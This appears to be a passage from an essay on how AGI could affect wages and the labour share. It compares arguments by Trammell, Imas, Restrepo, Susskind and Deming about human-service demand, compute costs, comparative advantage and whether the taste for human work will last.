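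In the model, the labour share depends heavily on how far new products raise the ceiling. At K = 1, workers receive 9% of income. If everyone then gets ten times as many machine goods and no new products appear, the labour share rises to 99%. If new products instead raise the ceiling tenfold, and people need ten times as many goods to get equally close to it, the share falls to 1%. For the share to stay at 9%, the ceiling would have to rise about threefold. When the share falls to 1%, a worker's pay still buys as many machine goods as before, and better ones, but everyone else's income has grown tenfold.

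Trammell admits that people could be a special case. Audiences would rather watch humans than computers play chess, and it is hard to imagine them paying more to watch robots play football. Fans may prefer Lionel Messi to any robot, however much is spent on building it. But newcomers have taken sales from plenty of brands with loyal customers who care where a product comes from. Past experience of haircuts, nursing and teaching is not much help, because until now nobody could build a machine that did those jobs.

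### Rich people who would rather invest

The rich also compete for status by owning things. Trammell points to sports teams, media companies and space companies, and to the ranking of the world's richest people. If a billionaire wants to own more shares than a rival, the money goes into machines and companies instead of butlers. Trammell argues that once machines build machines, just two people competing in this way could in principle drive the labour share to zero.

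A few such people can have so much influence because their savings compound. Suppose two owners start equally rich and both earn 5% a year after inflation. One spends four-fifths of the return and the other reinvests all of it. After a hundred years, the saver owns 98% of their combined wealth, and what the economy produces depends mostly on what the saver wants.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas replied that such people have in the past built libraries and bought a lot of things, and that they eventually die. If machines became plentiful, the return on owning more of them would fall, and the rich would have less reason to save. Trammell agreed that heirs and foundations have usually spent great fortunes, but thought this might stop if people lived much longer. Patel suggested that a trust set up to keep accumulating would have the same effect.

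If one robot can build a hundred others in a year, the price of robots can fall so far that their total value shrinks even as their number grows rapidly, while the number of ballet dancers stays the same. Even an enormous building programme might then take only a small share of national income. But if investment took half of all income and needed no human work, workers could get at most the other half, even if all consumer spending went to them.

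### Imas's reply and Trammell's answer

Imas accepts that new products will appear, but denies that they will outweigh the move towards human service. He thinks singers and other performers are a misleading example, because the relational sector also includes care, teaching and hospitality, where he expects personal contact to become the core of the job. He also argues that artisans lost out to factories when most households could afford only the cheaper shirt or chair. He expects some demand for handmade goods to return once the basics cost very little.

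Imas sees today's rich as a preview of future consumers, because they can already buy almost anything a factory makes and still pay for handmade clothes and private chefs. Trammell replied in the comments under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still receive almost none of total income, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. He thinks today's rich buy human service partly because nobody has yet invented the machine-made things they would like better. Imas responded that a medieval lord had no automated alternatives, whereas a billionaire has plenty and still chooses people.

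In their exchange, Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the relational sector may have grown a lot already and could keep growing. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how much of a nurse's or barista's work people buy because a person does it.

Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to answer this. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks. If patients would pay 30 dollars more to hear a diagnosis from a doctor than from software of the same quality, that 30 dollars is the relational value of the doctor's visit. Such a survey would be useful, but it could cover only products that people can already imagine. I think Imas's evidence is a reasonable guide to the next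 decade or two in rich countries, but a poor guide to the long run. Trammell's case for the long run is stronger, because people have kept inventing new things to spend money on for a thousand years, though it also rests on analogies.

### Work that isn't worth automating

People may keep service jobs for reasons other than customers' wish for human company. Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which the economy needs to keep growing, and "supplementary" ones, which it could do without. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* that Restrepo counts energy, infrastructure and science as bottlenecks, and hospitality, customer support and his own profession as supplementary. The owners of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, would turn to the bottlenecks first and might never replace waiters.

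Demand for human service protects jobs better than it protects pay. In Restrepo's model, the cost of the computing power needed to do a job sets the job's value. If replacing a barista takes 30 dollars' worth of computing an hour, the barista can earn up to about 30 dollars an hour, plus any premium customers pay for a human. If the computing cost falls to 5 dollars, the limit falls to about 5 dollars plus that premium.

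Restrepo concludes that the labour share goes to zero because computing power can keep growing and the number of people can't. Lichtenberg reports Restrepo's figures as an eventual 10^54 calculations a second for the economy's computers and about 10^18 for all human brains. The second figure looks low, since a common estimate of 10^15 for a single brain would give nearly 10^25 for eight billion people, but the labour share would be negligible either way.

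Restrepo argues that total wages would still be no lower than before AGI, because people could always withdraw into an economy without AI and produce what they do now, so they would accept the new arrangement only if it was at least as good. But workers would need land and energy to withdraw, and the owners of AI might have bid up the price of both. Restrepo's claim that average wages rise assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Total wages can also hold steady while some workers lose badly, and he warns that inequality may rise sharply if AI improves in sudden jumps.

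*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo's paper, shows how much the prediction of a zero labour share depends on machines being able to do every essential task. It divides production into thinking and physical work and assumes that spending on each is a fixed fraction of income. If the physical fraction is 20% and only people can do one essential physical task, workers end up with 20% of income, however much computing power there is. A service that customers accept only from a person would have the same effect if it were equally essential, but Restrepo lists hospitality among the activities the economy can grow without.

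*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a different objection, that people will remain essential for checking what AI produces and taking responsibility for it. That might keep auditors and engineers well paid, but it does little for hotel receptionists.

### Comparative advantage

The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits to automation that could remain even if machines were better than people at every task: general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits.

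The general equilibrium limit comes from comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the job that requires giving up the least other work. Suppose a robot can serve 40 customers or pack 400 parcels an hour, and a person can serve 20 customers or pack 20 parcels. The robot gives up ten parcels for each customer it serves, while the person gives up only one. The robot should therefore pack and the person should serve, even though the robot is better at both jobs.

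That gives the person a job, but the job may not pay enough to live on. If packing a parcel earns 5 cents, a robot makes 20 dollars an hour in the warehouse and is worth moving to serving only if each customer pays more than 50 cents. The person can then earn up to 10 dollars an hour. If robots become so common that packing earns half a cent a parcel, the person can earn at most 1 dollar an hour. Susskind argues more generally that even if tasks remain for people, there may not be enough demand to pay them well.

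His preference limit covers the reasons people might want a human because they are human. They may find beauty in human work, admire human achievement or want someone who actually feels what they feel. Chess remains very popular although computers play it far better. But chess is a poor guide to employment, since most people who enjoy it don't pay anyone to play it.

The moral limit covers tasks that people believe a human ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong for a machine to serve food, so this limit does little to protect most service jobs. Susskind also doubts how firm the limit is, because people who care at all about results may drop their objection once machines get much better results.

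Deming argues that people's comparative advantage might lie in dealing with other people, because humans learn from very few examples. Patel estimates that AI systems need between several thousand and a million times as many. AI makes up for this because it can easily copy what it has learned. That works well for software but badly for relationships, because getting to know one person doesn't tell you much about the next. Deming cites an experiment in which people and AI models predicted how a player would behave in a game. People improved as they watched more rounds, and the models didn't. He expects newer models to do better at such tests, but bases his argument on how people learn rather than on current scores.

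In hospitality, the argument applies better to neighbourhood cafés than to motorway hotels, because staff need to see the same customers often to learn much about them. Even so, software used at every branch of a café could serve a customer more often than any one barista could. Deming also notes that comparative advantage preserves work for people only if AI has something better to do. If AI could copy itself without limit and at no cost, it could both pack the parcels and serve the customers.

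### Whether the taste will last

According to Deming, the economist Jason Abaluck doubts that later generations will care as much about having a person involved. Today's customers learned what good service is from people, but someone who grows up with a patient AI tutor may not see a human one as special. Habit also seemed to matter in the campus parcel study. Susskind goes further, suggesting that people may come to admire some things because a machine made them.

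Imas told Patel that evolution might instead strengthen the preference for human company, because people who insist on it are more likely to find a partner and have children than people content with an AI. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, natural selection takes many generations, while tastes in service can change within one, as they did when passengers got used to lifts without operators.

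In Trammell's model, the effect of a weaker taste for human service depends on whether machines keep offering new products. If they stop, workers still receive most of the income even when the taste is only a tenth as strong. If they continue, the same weakening cuts the labour share from 1% to about 0.1%.
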